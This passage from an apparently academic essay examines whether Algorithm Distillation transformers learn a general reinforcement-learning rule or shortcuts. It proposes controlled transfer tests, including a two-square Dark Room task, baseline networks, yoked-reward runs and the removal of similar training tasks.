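The button task shows that a failure to transfer does not prove a network learned a shortcut. In that task, He and colleagues' network was running TD learning with a measure of similarity that did not fit, although the error curves alone might have suggested that it had memorized something about placing objects. AD's transformer could be in the same position. It might contain a sound rule for updating values that depends on a map of a nine-by-nine room, and the rule would then produce nonsense wherever the map did not apply.

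Poor training histories can cause failures too. When Son and colleagues replaced their source algorithm with one they had not tuned for these tasks, the success rate of a model related to AD fell from 95% to 17% on picking up and placing objects. Some tests may also be too hard for any learner. An agent that never comes across a reward, for example, has nothing to learn from, and Polubarov and colleagues cite researchers who consider it unrealistic to adapt to unseen Meta-World tasks without additional information.

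Success is ambiguous for the opposite reason. With enough variety in training, almost any test task will resemble a training task, and the network can do well by recognizing which one. A defender of AD can rightly reply that every learner relies on assumptions about its tasks, including A3C, which works only if similar observations call for similar actions, so no test could show a learner free of assumptions. But assuming that a reward marks a fixed place is much more restrictive than assuming only that actions with good consequences are worth repeating. Transfer tests can measure that difference if they vary the assumptions one at a time.

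### A test that would answer both objections

To prevent unfamiliar inputs from causing the failure, the experimenters could change only what earns a reward in Dark Room. Suppose two squares each give a reward of 1 when the agent arrives, but neither gives another until the agent has visited the other square. If the first square is four moves from the start and the second is four moves from the first, an agent that walks back and forth can earn five rewards in 20 steps. An agent that stays at the first rewarded square it reaches earns only one. Even a learner that looks only at its current square could earn all five by walking in a loop. The experimenters should still confirm that the source algorithm can learn the task from scratch and that the transformer's context is long enough for it.

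The same test should include networks whose procedures we know, so that AD's score can be compared with theirs. One network could be trained on the hand-written teacher of Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, which follows the return rule. Another could run SARSA updates, like the network of Liang and Lai. If the SARSA network also failed, AD's failure would not be evidence that it had learned a shortcut.

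Every model would need a run in which its rewards were copied step by step from another agent's record, so that they didn't depend on its own actions. Any improvement in that run would be due to something other than reward.

For tests with a new body or new sensors, the Vintix design suggests a way to separate the learning rule from the inputs it depends on. Experimenters could freeze the shared transformer and train only new input and output layers on records of random play. The layers would be trained to identify the action that led from one observation to the next, a task without rewards or examples of improvement. If the model then learned from reward in the new domain, the transformer already had the learning rule but couldn't use it with the unfamiliar format. Experimenters could test whether the new layers alone explain the result by adding layers trained the same way to a transformer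 from expert distillation.

When a model succeeds on a new task, experimenters should do the reverse, removing the most similar tasks from the training set and training again. Suppose a model trained on XLand tasks learns to use a key on a box. The experimenters could replace every training task in which one object acts on another with a different kind of task, keeping the total the same, and repeat the test. The retrained model should fail if the original had only recognized a familiar pattern, but it should still improve, perhaps more slowly, if the original had learned a general rule.
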